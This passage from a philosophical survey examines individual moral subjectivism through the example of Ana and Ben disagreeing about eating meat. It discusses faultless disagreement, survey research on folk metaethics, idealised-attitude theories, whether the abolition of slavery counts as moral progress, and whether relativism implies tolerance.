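3. Her code forbids eating meat and his permits it, so both are correct.
4. Ana can know all this about Ben, and Ben can know it about Ana. They can agree that the claim is true relative to her code and false relative to his.
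5. Nothing then remains for them to disagree about, any more than for the people in Canberra and Boston.

According to contextualists, Ana and Ben are making different claims. Francén thinks Kölbel's view is hardly an improvement, because it implies that they are making the same claim about different moralities.

MacFarlane would reject the second step. He thinks that we should judge both people by the code of whoever is assessing them, and not each by their own. The results are as follows:

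| | Assessed by Ana's code | Assessed by Ben's code |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's acceptance of the claim | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Ben's rejection of the claim | Inaccurate | Accurate |

In each column of the table, only one of Ana and Ben is accurate. MacFarlane says two people disagree if one accepts a claim the other rejects and they can't both be accurate from the standpoint of the person assessing them. Francén's argument involves judging Ana from the first column and Ben from the second, which no actual assessor does.

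Dreier replies that we could draw the same table for "Sydney is nearby". If you reject the sentence in Boston and Egan accepts it in Canberra, your rejection is accurate and Egan's acceptance is inaccurate as assessed from Boston, and the reverse is true as assessed from Canberra. By MacFarlane's definition, then, you and Egan disagree, but in fact you don't. A truth relativist has to say that the table is correct for "wrong" but not for "nearby", and the table doesn't show why.

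MacFarlane answers that the difference lies in what people do. We challenge one another's moral assertions and, when challenged, try to show that our own were accurate. Nobody does this with "nearby". Dreier invents a game to show that this isn't enough either. In it, people say "It is throbby in here" whenever they have a headache. I say it, and you, who feel fine, challenge me. I hold my head and reach for the ibuprofen, which proves that my assertion was accurate from my perspective. Even if we followed these rules all day, all that would be happening is that I have a headache and you don't. Challenges make sense only if the states of mind behind them already disagree, so challenging can't be what makes them disagree.

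MacFarlane also suggests that the point of such challenges is to align people's attitudes. We find controversy uncomfortable, which gives us a reason to coordinate. Dreier notes that this is close to Stevenson's view. He also thinks it gets the order of explanation wrong, because I feel challenged by your attitude only if I already see it as disagreeing with mine.

Truth relativists therefore still face the problem, though they have one advantage over contextualists. They can explain why Ben can say "Ana thinks eating meat is wrong, and I think it isn't", since on their account "wrong" contributes the same thing in both halves. Ana and Ben's opposed attitudes to the same meals still seem to be what makes this a conflict and not just a difference like the one between Canberra and Boston.

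### Why should Ben's opinion make Ana doubt hers?

Suppose some combination of these replies succeeds, and Ana and Ben really do disagree although neither is at fault. Their situation is still odd, because people often take a moral disagreement as a reason to think again, and it is hard to see why they should if nobody has made a mistake.

Sodoma illustrates this with a restaurant bill. Five friends decide to split it evenly and work out the shares in their heads. One is confident that each share is $43, then hears that a friend is equally confident that it is $45. She now has a reason to redo the sum. If the two had disagreed about whether liquorice is tasty, neither would have had a reason to reconsider. Sodoma calls a disagreement's power to give us reason for doubt its epistemic significance. She thinks moral disagreements have a degree of significance somewhere between these two cases,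 and certainly more than the disagreement about liquorice.

Crispin Wright set out an argument that shows why disagreement about the bill matters. Suppose one person accepts a claim, another accepts its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. If the claim is true, the second person believes something false. If it is false, the first person does. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake after all. Truth relativists avoid this conclusion by holding that Ben makes a mistake only if what he believes is false relative to his own code, not whenever he rejects something that is true relative to Ana's.

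But if Ana ought to believe whatever is true relative to her code, then learning that Ben's code is different gives her no reason to doubt that she has followed her own. Suikkanen concludes that we would then be confused to reconsider our moral views when we meet people with other standards, unless relativists can explain this practice some other way. Dugas similarly argues that Kölbel's account of faultless disagreement conflicts with the role disagreement plays when people investigate a question together.

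Disagreement in attitude doesn't help here. If no common standard applies to Ana's and Ben's attitudes, their clash gives Ana a reason to argue with Ben or avoid eating with him, but no reason to wonder whether she is right.

Sodoma thinks the proposal about words can do better. If the word "wrong" has a purpose, only some standards will suit it. She mentions Sundell's example of someone baking cupcakes who applies "tasty" by a standard unsuited to baking. What he says may be true by his standard, but he is still making a mistake. Similarly, Ana might be applying "wrong" by a poor standard, and her disagreement with Ben could be the first sign of it. Or their standards might suit the word's purpose equally well, in which case the disagreement would be faultless. Ana can't tell in advance which it is, so she has some reason to reconsider, though less than the friend with the restaurant bill.

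This is an attractive account of how moral disagreement feels, but it requires relativists to concede that some moral standards are better than others. Sodoma accepts this. On her view, two moral systems are equally valid only when they serve their purpose equally well. Relativists like Wong, who think morality exists to make cooperation possible, can agree fairly easily.

An individual subjectivist may not be able to treat Ben's disagreement as a reason for Ana to doubt that her moral code does its job, because she has to say where that job comes from. If the job of a moral code is to help people live together, then Ana's code can fail at it whatever her attitudes are. This concedes a lot to objectivism, because codes are then judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the person who holds them. If Ana's own purposes decide what her code is for, the subjectivist avoids that concession,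 but Ana loses much of her reason for doubt, since Ben's code may serve his purposes and have no bearing on hers.

An individual subjectivist can give a more modest explanation that doesn't require ranking codes. Ben's opinion can be evidence about what Ana's own code implies. Suppose Ben grew up next door and has nearly always reacted as she does to cheating, cruelty and broken promises. If he sees nothing wrong with eating meat, she might wonder whether she has misread her own standards or overlooked some fact about farms. His opinion would tell her much less if he came from far away and reacted differently to almost everything. So disagreement should worry her more when it comes from people whose moral reactions are usually like hers.

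This gives subjectivists a reason for doubt that can be stronger or weaker, and it fits many ordinary cases. But it treats Ben's disagreement only as evidence that Ana may have the facts wrong or misunderstand her own code. Once she knows that she has made neither mistake, nothing he says could give her further reason to doubt her code. An objectivist will say that this is when meeting a thoughtful person with a different morality should be most unsettling.

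Objectivists can accept that moral disagreement may be faultless in some sense. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) defends the view that moral realists can allow this if we understand fault in terms of how people form their beliefs. Two detectives might each reason impeccably from the evidence they have and name different culprits. One is wrong, but neither has been careless. If people mean this when they say that neither Ana nor Ben is at fault, they aren't saying that both are right, so subjectivists can't count that judgment as support.

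### What people say when researchers ask them

Moore rested his case on a claim about what people think, which psychologists and philosophers have since tried to test. They usually ask participants whether two people who make opposite moral judgements could both be right. Researchers count "no" as objectivist and "yes" as relativist, or at least non-objectivist.

In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley used a version of this method to compare moral statements with statements about facts, conventions and tastes. Participants treated many moral statements much more like facts than like tastes, though their answers varied by issue. Early results like these seemed to show that ordinary people are objectivists.

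Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that participants had been imagining a dispute between people like themselves. In their 2011 studies, which Sodoma describes, students read about a severe moral transgression that one of their classmates thought was wrong and someone else did not. The person who disagreed was either another classmate, called Sam; a member of the Mamilons, an isolated tribe with a traditional warrior culture; or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated the statement that at least one of the two must be wrong, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree").

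Students agreed most when the dissenter was Sam and less when the dissenter came from somewhere very different. Sodoma reports these averages, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread) in brackets:

| Who disagreed with the classmate | Each student read one version | Each student read all the versions side by side |
|---|---|---|
| A Mamilon | 4.4 (2.05) | 4.3 (2.11) |
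| A Pentar | 3.2 (2.28) | 3.7 (1.97) |

Sarkissian and his colleagues took the pattern to show that people are closer to relativism than earlier studies had suggested, at least once they think about radically different ways of life. But Sodoma points out that the averages for Mamilons and Pentars are near the midpoint of 4, so the students didn't clearly deny that somebody must be mistaken. She thinks this fits her view that disagreement between communities may indicate a mistake but doesn't have to.

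Neither reading is secure. If equal numbers of students had chosen each of the seven answers, the standard deviation would have been 2. The actual standard deviations are about 2 or higher, so the students can't have clustered around the middle. Many must have agreed that someone had to be wrong while many others denied it, and an average of 4 may describe hardly any of them. Sodoma also thinks that disagreement doesn't always mean somebody is wrong, so a student who shared her view should have disagreed with the statement.

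The results for Sam are awkward for individual subjectivists, but subjectivists can reply that students may assume a classmate's code is much like their own, in which case one of the two has probably misapplied it. To test this, an experimenter would need to tell students that Sam has thought the matter through and that his whole moral outlook differs from theirs.

Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe then asked about disagreement and mistake separately. They reported in 2018 that in some moral conflicts, people say that the two speakers disagree but that neither has to be incorrect. This blocks the step in Moore's objection from "Ana and Ben disagree" to "Ana and Ben can't both be right". Khoo and Knobe suggest that speakers who disagree may be making incompatible proposals about what to accept for the purposes of the conversation. Ana proposes that she and Ben proceed on the basis that eating meat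 is wrong, Ben rejects the proposal, and they can't proceed both ways. If this is correct, subjectivists can accept that Ana and Ben disagree without contradicting themselves. But somebody might also reject a proposal because it is inconvenient, so subjectivists still need to explain why Ben's refusal should count as a *moral* disagreement.

Other researchers have asked whether people take the same view of all moral questions. In 2013 Jennifer Wright and colleagues let participants decide which issues were moral, in case researchers had been imposing their own idea of morality. Participants still treated some of the issues they called moral as having a single right answer and others as not. Sodoma notes that this pattern is commonly called metaethical pluralism. It poses a difficulty for both objectivists and subjectivists, since each offers one account of every moral judgement.

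### Do the experiments measure relativism?

An answer to "Can both be right?" could mean several things. A participant who says yes may think, as a subjectivist does, that moral truth depends on a person's code. She may think that the two people mean different things by "wrong", as a contextualist would say, or that nobody is right because there is nothing to be right about. She may only mean that both people are reasonable, like the detectives, or she may be reluctant to call a stranger mistaken. A participant who says no might believe in objective moral facts, or he might just be siding with his classmate against someone who condones a terrible act.

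The characters in the stories make this worse, because it is hard to know whether a creature that cares mainly about pentagons is making moral judgements at all. Students who thought it was not could deny that either side had to be mistaken without being relativists about morality.

Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright raised a more basic doubt in 2019, which Sodoma takes seriously. Participants may have opinions about disagreement but none about whether morality is objective, because they have never considered the question. In 2020, Pölzler and Wright published studies in which participants chose from a wider range of explained positions. Most of the answers were non-objectivist, and they varied from question to question. Participants are more likely to understand what they are choosing when the positions are explained first, but it is then less certain that they held the view before the study.

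So the evidence counts against Moore's confidence that anyone who looks at the question fairly will see the answer, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about what people think.

All this concerns individual subjectivism as a theory of what people mean when they call something wrong. Some subjectivists might instead be proposing a change in how we use the word. They might think that most people do intend to contradict one another about objective moral facts, but that there are no such facts, and that we would do better to use "wrong" relative to each person's code from now on. A survey of present usage couldn't refute that proposal, just as a survey of how people used "atom" when they took atoms to be indivisible couldn't have shown that physicists were wrong to keep using the word. Moore's point would then become a question about what we would lose by making the change. Ana and Ben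 could each speak truly about meat, but they would need another way to express their disagreement.

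## Can a person be mistaken, and can morality improve?

Even without Ben to disagree with her, Ana may wonder whether eating meat is really wrong. If simple subjectivism is true, she is wondering whether she disapproves of eating meat, and she can find out by picturing a plate of bacon and noticing how she feels. Suikkanen counts this as an attraction of such views, because they explain how people can know right from wrong by reflecting on their own attitudes. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006) treats the same feature as a reason to reject them, arguing that if having an attitude is enough to make it right for you, you have nothing to learn about morality and thinking harder about it is a waste of time.

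### Mistakes a subjectivist can admit

On the simplest version of subjectivism, Ana can make only one kind of moral mistake, which is to misjudge her own attitudes. Suppose she says that there is nothing wrong with eating marshmallows, unaware that the gelatin in them comes from pigs. She has no feeling against eating marshmallows, so what she says is true. Subjectivists who appeal to her whole moral code can say that she is mistaken, because her code forbids eating any part of an animal, whatever she feels about marshmallows. She can also fail to notice what her principles imply. If she condemns needless suffering and knows how dairy farms treat calves, but has never connected the two, she may be mistaken when she says that drinking milk is fine.

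That covers much of what people do when they think about morality, but it leaves out mistakes in the basic standards that the rest of a code follows from. Suppose Ben gives an animal's pain no weight, and this doesn't depend on any factual belief or deeper principle. Then nothing he could learn about farms, his feelings or his reasoning would show that he is wrong about meat. He can ask whether he really holds this standard, but if his present code determines what is morally true, he can't also ask whether the standard is correct.

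A subjectivist might reply that a mistake is always a failure to meet some standard, so nobody can be mistaken about their most basic standard. This is consistent, but it fits badly with how people describe a change of heart. John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s, before he became a clergyman, and later wrote that he had felt no scruples about the trade at the time. In 1788 he published a pamphlet against it, calling it "a business at which my heart now shudders". He thought the trade had already been terrible when he took part in it.

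### Attitudes after reflection

Some subjectivists allow for such mistakes by tying moral truth to idealised attitudes. On this view, "Eating meat is wrong" is true relative to Ana if she would disapprove of eating meat once she knew the relevant facts and imagined them vividly.

Ana ate meat with a clear conscience at twenty and condemns it at forty. Suppose her moral code at twenty gave no weight to animals' pain, so adding facts about farms to it wouldn't have implied that eating meat was wrong. Suppose also that if she had vividly imagined how the pigs lived and died, she would have been appalled and her code would have changed. Then "Eating meat is fine" was true relative to her actual attitudes at twenty and false relative to her idealised ones. At forty she can truly say "I was wrong" because of how she was already disposed to react at twenty, not because of her later opinion.

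Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, published in 1952, used idealised attitudes for a different purpose, to settle moral questions for everybody. According to Firth, an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it, so Ana and Ben couldn't both be right about meat. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no personal stake, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth didn't let the observer start with knowledge of moral facts, because the theory would then explain moral truth by moral truth. But if two observers could fit Firth's description and still react differently, the theory would give no single answer.

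An individual subjectivist needs a separate standard for each person. Theories by Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis can supply one, though they mainly concern what is good or valuable, not which acts are wrong. In 1979 Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant facts. In 1986 Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. Your actual position matters because a fully informed Ana would have no use for a book about farming but might well want the actual Ana to read one. Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. His "we" can be limited to the speaker and people with similar dispositions. To turn these ideas into a subjectivist account of wrongness, we replace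 what the informed person would want with what she would disapprove of.

The repair makes moral inquiry much harder, which answers the complaint that it was too easy. Ana can no longer settle whether eating meat is wrong by noticing how she feels, since her feelings are only evidence of how she would feel if she knew more. Critics now object that it is too hard, because nobody could know much about what such a well-informed person would think.

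### Why should informed attitudes count?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges subjectivists to justify idealization in their own terms. David Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out the challenge and tries to meet it.

Enoch compares idealisation to looking after a watch. You charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned because a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and you would have no reason to improve the watch. An objectivist can similarly say that informed people are better at discovering what is wrong. But if Ana's attitudes make things wrong, it is unclear why a subjectivist should want to improve those attitudes before consulting them.

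A subjectivist could say that idealised attitudes give more believable answers than actual attitudes do. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because many theories could be adjusted to give those answers, and a good theory needs something else in its favour. Lewis pointed out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume there is an independent fact to discover. But he allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our idea of value could keep this practice without assuming such a fact.

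Sobel looks for a better justification by considering how we might find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have her cleanse her palate between tastings, make sure she is equally hungry each time and change the order of the flavours. We can have good reasons to take these steps without believing that some flavour is her favourite independently of her reactions. We want her to react to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it is. A woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that she can't have with him.

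This reasoning carries over fairly well to Ana. If at twenty she approved of eating bacon while picturing pigs in a meadow, she wasn't approving of how farmers actually produced her bacon. Sobel defends idealisation only for theories of what is good for a person, though he thinks the defence extends to reasons for action. Enoch was unpersuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

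Even if Sobel is right, he has justified only those improvements that help a person see what she is judging. Firth's observer also has to be impartial, and an individual subjectivist can't easily add that requirement. If Ben's code favours humans over animals, asking what he would think if he were impartial between species assumes that his code is wrong on the point in dispute.

Newton's life suggests that information may not be enough either. He worked on slave ships for years and saw how the captives lived and died, but felt no scruples. A subjectivist may well be right to say that Newton saw their suffering without vividly imagining what it was like to be one of them. But if vividly imagining their suffering means caring about it, the procedure includes a moral attitude that some people lack, and the subjectivist has to explain why those people should be judged by it.

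### Can anyone compare all the options?

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher, described the informed person as having a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like, emotionally as well as intellectually. In the 1990s Connie Rosati and Sobel, among others, doubted that one person could have such a forecast of every life open to them. Sobel's example was a first kiss. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. After a few, you would no longer be that person. We could imagine wiping your memory after each kiss and restoring all the memories at the end, but you would then compare them as someone who remembers hundreds of first kisses. It isn't obvious why that person's preferences should settle what is good for you.

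Moral questions pose a further difficulty because the experiences that matter are often someone else's. To judge factory farming with a perfect forecast, Ana would have to know what a sow's life is like for the sow.

Subjectivists can require less information. As Sobel points out, Lewis required only an accurate imagination, not knowledge of every truth, and Bernard Williams required only that a person avoid false beliefs. Ana can come to understand the treatment of pigs much better without knowing exactly how it feels to be a pig, and she doesn't have to compare every life she might lead. This seems sensible, but the less information the theory requires, the more likely it is that some further fact would have changed her mind. The subjectivist must then explain why that fact doesn't count.

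The order in which Ana learns things may also affect her final views. Suppose she watches a film secretly shot in a slaughterhouse and then spends a month with a family who keep a few pigs. The film influences how she sees everything on the family's farm, and she comes to condemn all meat. If she had visited the family first, she might have condemned only factory farming. She would know the same facts either way, so knowing all the facts doesn't determine her idealised attitudes.

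Picking one order as correct would often mean picking the result. A better reply is to consider every reasonable order and say that:

- an act is wrong relative to Ana if she would end up disapproving of it in all of them;
- it is not wrong relative to her if she would end up disapproving of it in none;
- otherwise, there is no truth relative to her about whether it is wrong.

On this proposal, Ana can be right that factory farming is wrong, while her question about the family's pigs has no answer. Most people can accept that a few moral questions are like this. But nobody knows how often a person's conclusions depend on which book she happened to read first, and if they usually do, the theory leaves her with few moral truths.

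### Cruel people who have thought it through

Information and coherence won't make everyone decent. Sharon Street (2009) discusses Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, his aims fit together perfectly, and when he vividly imagines his victims' pain, he likes what he imagines. His idealised attitudes are therefore the same as his actual ones, and torture isn't wrong relative to them.

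Street, whose theory concerns reasons for action, accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people. She thinks this seems more shocking than it is because we picture an ordinary human tyrant. Real tyrants usually have friends, fears and conflicting values that could count against cruelty by their own standards, and someone without any of these would be stranger than anyone in history.

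On the appraiser version, Ana's condemnation of Caligula can be true, and so can her condemnation of the racist who lives up to a racist code. But she can't say that Caligula has overlooked a fact or reasoned badly. Objectivists still think he is mistaken. They may be right, but calling him mistaken gives them no better way to persuade him than Ana has.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he was right, a coherent Caligula is impossible. But Ana's and Ben's idealised attitudes would then agree too, and moral truth would no longer vary from person to person. His argument therefore offers little help to an individual subjectivist, who needs people's attitudes to still differ after reflection.

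Idealisation also treats Ana differently from other people, in a way that Andy Egan pointed out in 2007 when criticising the expressivist Simon Blackburn. Suppose Ana wonders whether a standard she would keep after every possible improvement might still be mistaken. On the idealised view, she is wondering whether her improved self would reject a standard that her improved self would keep, so the answer must be no. But she can consistently think that Ben would keep a mistaken standard after every improvement, since she judges his standard by her own idealised attitudes. So Ana seems to be immune to a kind of error that can affect everyone else, only because she is Ana, and Ben can draw the same conclusion about himself.

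In practice this gives Ana little comfort, because she never knows which of her standards would survive reflection. She therefore has reason to be humble about anything she actually believes. The theory still implies infallibility, but only for an imaginary Ana who has finished reflecting.

### Was the abolition of slavery an improvement?

If a person's code can improve only by that person's own standards, it is hard to say what it would mean for morality to improve over centuries. The abolition of slavery is the usual test case. Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865. Almost everyone now calls this moral progress, and a metaethical theory that had to deny it would be hard to believe.

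Some relativists do deny it. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, describe their argument, which is that we could compare the moralities of two cultures only from a standpoint outside both, and there isn't one. The same reasoning would apply to two people's codes. But people who call abolition progress may be making any of several claims:

| Claim about abolition | What would make it true | Can an individual subjectivist say it? |
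|---|---|---|
| People's codes changed | Many people accepted slavery, and later most people condemned it | Yes |
| People came closer to standards they already held | Their earlier codes, together with the facts, condemned slavery | Yes, of people whose codes did |
| The change was good by the speaker's code | The speaker's code condemns slavery | Yes |
| The change was good whatever anyone's code may be | Slavery is wrong independently of all codes | No |

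The claim that moral codes have changed is historical and doesn't imply that they have improved. *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that we also need moral criteria to tell whether a change was for the better.

One source of criteria is what people already believed. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) describes Michele Moody-Adams's view that moral progress is always local. On her view, we can say that the world has become freer by a particular conception of freedom, but not that it has become better without qualification. She thinks such progress consists in "semantic deepening", in which people gain a fuller understanding of a moral concept they already had. Newton, for example, knew the Golden Rule long before he applied it to the Africans on his ships. If the rule was part of his code, the slave trade violated that code all along, much as with Harman's imaginary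 slave owners.

But this describes only the people who changed their minds. Most people who condemn slavery today never approved of it. They were born later, and those who had approved of it died. On an individual view, a slaveholder's code didn't improve when he died and his great-granddaughter grew up with a different one. A cultural relativist can say that one society lasted through the whole period and came closer to its own ideals, but an individual subjectivist can point only to a succession of people with different codes. Sauer and colleagues report a related dispute among theorists of progress. Peter Singer, and also Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, think societies progress when enough of their members improve. Ruth Macklin thinks we should speak of moral progress only in things like institutions, practices and historical periods.

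Like any dissidents, though, enslaved people who condemned slavery were right relative to their own codes, whatever the majority thought.

Ana can also judge the change by her present code. When she says that slavery is wrong and that the world is better without it, both claims are true relative to that code. Whether she can add that slaveholders were *mistaken* depends on what moral sentences mean, as it does when she looks back on her own opinions at twenty. If a planter in 1750 said "Slavery is permissible" and his code permitted it, then under contextualism she has to admit that he said something true, while under truth relativism she can call his claim false.

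Pérez-Navarro (2023) uses this to defend relativism in *Friends with the good*. He argues that calling a past change progress is rational only if we take the earlier moral claims to be simply false and also remain open to changing our own minds. He thinks these two attitudes are compatible if moral truth is relative to the context of assessment. Ana can reject the planter's claim now, and if her code later changes, she will assess today's opinions by the new code.

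Pérez-Navarro goes further and claims that no other view allows for talk of moral progress. That is hard to accept, because an objectivist can also say that the planter's claim was false and that her own may turn out false, just as a doctor can reject the medicine of 1750 and expect later doctors to correct her. But he seems right that a relativist can have both attitudes without contradicting herself.

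Sodoma quotes Moody-Adams's argument that belief in moral progress makes constructive moral action possible for people who often fail to get the changes they hope for. A subjectivist can accept this, since a reformer can work for a world that is better by her own code. The reformer may find that less inspiring than believing she is on the side of moral truth.

### Progress or self-congratulation?

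The past will nearly always look worse by present standards. *Whither Moral Progress?* illustrates this worry with a random walk, a series of steps in random directions. If we measure progress only by closeness to our present moral views, even a random walk will appear to have been heading towards them.

Suppose a moral code consists of 20 yes-or-no verdicts, and in each generation one of them flips at random. On average, people *k* generations ago would have agreed with today's code on a share (1 + 0.9^*k*)/2 of the verdicts. That is 56% for twenty generations ago, 67% for ten, 80% for five and 95% for the generation just before ours. Looking back, we would see a steady rise towards our own opinions, although every change was random, and we would expect agreement with today's code to decline just as steadily in future generations.

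The blog Cold Takes describes two kinds of critic who complain that judging the past by today's standards is circular. Moral realists object because they care about what is objectively right, whatever people in the future may think. Others object because they think morality is strictly subjective and that nothing interesting can therefore be said about improving it.

The decline of slavery was probably not random drift. Sauer and colleagues discuss Michael Huemer's argument that moral change over recent centuries has had a coherent direction, away from slavery, torture and war, and that objective moral truths are part of the best explanation. Huemer thinks cognitive ability makes people both less biased and more prestigious, so the opinions of the least biased people tend to spread. Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster offer explanations without moral truths. On their accounts, liberal moralities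 spread because people are attracted to the safety they provide, and because liberal societies tend to be richer and better at cooperating.

A subjectivist can accept an explanation of that sort, but it doesn't show that the change was an improvement, because a trend can have a steady direction and a good explanation and still be bad. On Philip Kitcher's functional account, moral norms improve when they get better at overcoming failures of altruism. That provides a test, but an individual subjectivist can't apply it to everybody without giving up much of her view, and the same is true of the idea that every moral code has a job to do.

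Ana can better answer the charge of self-congratulation by appealing to idealised attitudes. She can judge both her own code and her grandparents' by the attitudes she would have after reflection, so she doesn't have to assume that her present code is the best one. She may find that her grandparents were right about some things she has come to neglect, such as caring for elderly parents.

The test can also identify some changes for the worse. Imagine a clergyman who goes the opposite way from Newton. He begins by condemning the slave trade, then invests in a ship, and within a few years he sees his old scruples as weakness. He approves of his change as much as Newton did of his own, and he calls it progress, which it is by his present code. But suppose he changed because the money was good and his partners lied to him about conditions on board, and that he would be horrified if he knew the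 truth. Then his idealised attitudes still condemn the trade, and he is wrong to call the change an improvement, even relative to himself.

If he would still approve after learning everything and imagining it vividly, the subjectivist has to say that he speaks truly, relative to his own idealised attitudes, when he calls the change progress. Ana also speaks truly, relative to hers, when she says he has become a worse man. An objectivist says that only one of them is right. The objectivist has to rely on her own moral judgement to decide which, so she too could be congratulating herself. But even after all the reflection anyone could do, she can still worry that she has the direction of progress backwards, whereas on the idealised view Ana could no longer have that worry.

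## Does the view call for tolerance or compromise?

If Ana and Ben are each right by their own codes, it can seem presumptuous of Ana to make Ben live by hers. Suppose their town is about to vote on banning the sale of meat. "Eating meat may be wrong for you," Ben tells her, "but it isn't wrong for me, so you ought to leave me alone." Many people think subjectivism leads to this conclusion, and some like subjectivism for that reason.

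Ben is asking for tolerance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word, tolerance is a policy of not interfering when people act on moral judgements that we reject, if the disagreement has no rational resolution. It doesn't require approval or indifference, so Ana can tolerate Ben's dinners while condemning them. Neighbours who see nothing wrong with eating meat aren't tolerating his dinners in this sense, because they don't object to them.

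### Does tolerance follow?

"Ana ought to leave Ben alone" is itself a moral judgement. If individual subjectivism is true, that judgement is true relative to moral codes that favour tolerance and false relative to codes that don't. Ana might hold that eating meat is wrong and that forcing people to give it up is also wrong. Relative to that code, she ought to vote against a ban on eating meat. But if her code gives more weight to preventing cruelty than to leaving people alone, she ought to vote for the ban. Subjectivism gives no reason to prefer either code.

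Switching to the agent version doesn't help Ben. Under that version, Ana is mistaken about his dinners, but voting is Ana's own act, so her code determines whether she may vote for the ban.

The blogger travistalks quotes an encyclopedia passage that makes the same point with an example about clothes. If I favour letting adults choose what they wear, then it is true relative to me that they may. If I were strongly against it, relativism would support my view just as well, and I could say so to anyone who cited relativism as a reason for me to be more tolerant.

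If Ben claims that tolerance is the one moral truth that holds for everybody, he gives up subjectivism about at least one moral judgement, and he has to explain why tolerance is objective when the wrongness of cruelty isn't. Objectivists can defend tolerance more easily. They can think Ben is mistaken about meat and still argue, as Locke and Mill did about other matters, that it would be wrong to force him to change.

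Critics sometimes make the opposite complaint, that relativists have to put up with anything. Pérez-Navarro answers in *The Way Things Go* that relativism is a view about what we are doing when we call something right or wrong, not about what is acceptable.

In 1984 Wong tried to connect relativism to tolerance by adding a moral principle. The principle is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If there is an objective truth about meat that reasoning could lead Ben to accept, Ana might be able to justify the ban to him. But if his code gives no weight to animals' pain, and no fact or argument would change that, any justification she offers will appeal to a value that has authority for her but not for him. Under the principle, she should then leave him alone. The principle therefore protects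 more people if relativism is true.

The argument works for people who accept the principle, but some codes don't include it. Wong derived it from Kant, who rejected relativism, so a relativist needs other grounds for it. The principle also has the unwelcome result that a coherent sadist whom no argument could move would have a stronger claim to be left alone than a muddled one. An exception for acts that harm others could avoid this, but Ana and Ben would disagree about whether it applies to him, because she thinks that eating meat harms others, namely pigs.

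Wong has since argued that any adequate morality includes a value he calls accommodation, which means keeping peaceful relations with people we disagree with, learning from them and compromising with them. This would give everyone a reason to be tolerant, but it depends on Wong's claim that every morality has to support cooperation, which isn't relativist.

### Are relativists more tolerant?

People who accept relativism might be more tolerant even if relativism doesn't imply that they should be. Collier-Spruel, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Relativism or tolerance?*, studied this with more than 3,200 people in nine samples. Participants completed new questionnaires on moral relativism and moral tolerance, along with measures of 40 other characteristics. The two attitudes overlapped but were distinct. Relativists tended to have liberal political views and to put less weight on moral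 values. Tolerant people were only slightly more liberal and tended to care more about a broad range of moral values, both liberal and conservative.

According to a summary two of the researchers wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, tolerant people tended to score higher on relativism, but 71% of the people who scored low on relativism scored high on tolerance. So most people who leaned towards objectivism also described themselves as tolerant.

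A correlation like this doesn't show that relativism makes people tolerant, since tolerance may instead lead people to relativism. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Yilmaz and colleagues in which manipulating people's tolerance of other groups reduced their belief in objective morality.

Moss and colleagues suggest that people call morality relative partly to signal that they will tolerate disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read what they believed was another person's answer to a question about moral disagreement. The answer said either that at most one side could be correct or that each side could be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the person who gave the second, relativist answer as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character. So people expect relativists to be tolerant, which may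 help explain why Ben's argument sounds natural. Participants in a second study, though, rated objectivists as more serious about morality. There is less evidence that expecting relativists to be tolerant affects what people say about their own views. In the last study, the researchers told participants that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them, and this had no effect on whether they gave relativist answers.

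Even if accepting relativism made people more tolerant, it wouldn't give them a reason to be, just as a glass of wine may make someone more forgiving without being an argument for forgiveness. Jesse Prinz has claimed that relativism has the advantage of making people who accept it more tolerant, even if it doesn't justify tolerance. But this assumes that tolerance is good, which individual subjectivists think is true only relative to some people's moral codes. And even if tolerance is good, the fact that believing relativism promotes it wouldn't show that relativism is true.

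### Does subjectivism have any moral consequences?

Subjectivism might have other moral consequences even if it doesn't imply tolerance. Suikkanen, in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, distinguishes a claim about moral language from a claim about which acts are right. Metaethical subjectivism, as he uses the term, is simple subjectivism. Normative subjectivism is the view that all and only the acts I approve of are right, and all and only the acts I disapprove of are wrong. Suikkanen holds that metaethical subjectivism entails normative subjectivism. We can spell out the inference with Ana as the speaker:

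1. "Eating meat is wrong", as Ana uses it, is true if and only if Ana disapproves of eating meat.
2. "Eating meat is wrong", as Ana uses it, is true if and only if eating meat is wrong.
3. So, Ana can conclude, eating meat is wrong if and only if she disapproves of it.

She can repeat this for every kind of act, so she has to accept that her disapproval perfectly matches what is wrong. Suikkanen thinks this is implausible enough to be a good reason to reject the metaethical view.

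According to travistalks, however, subjectivism has no moral implications, because it only describes what people are doing when they call things right or wrong.

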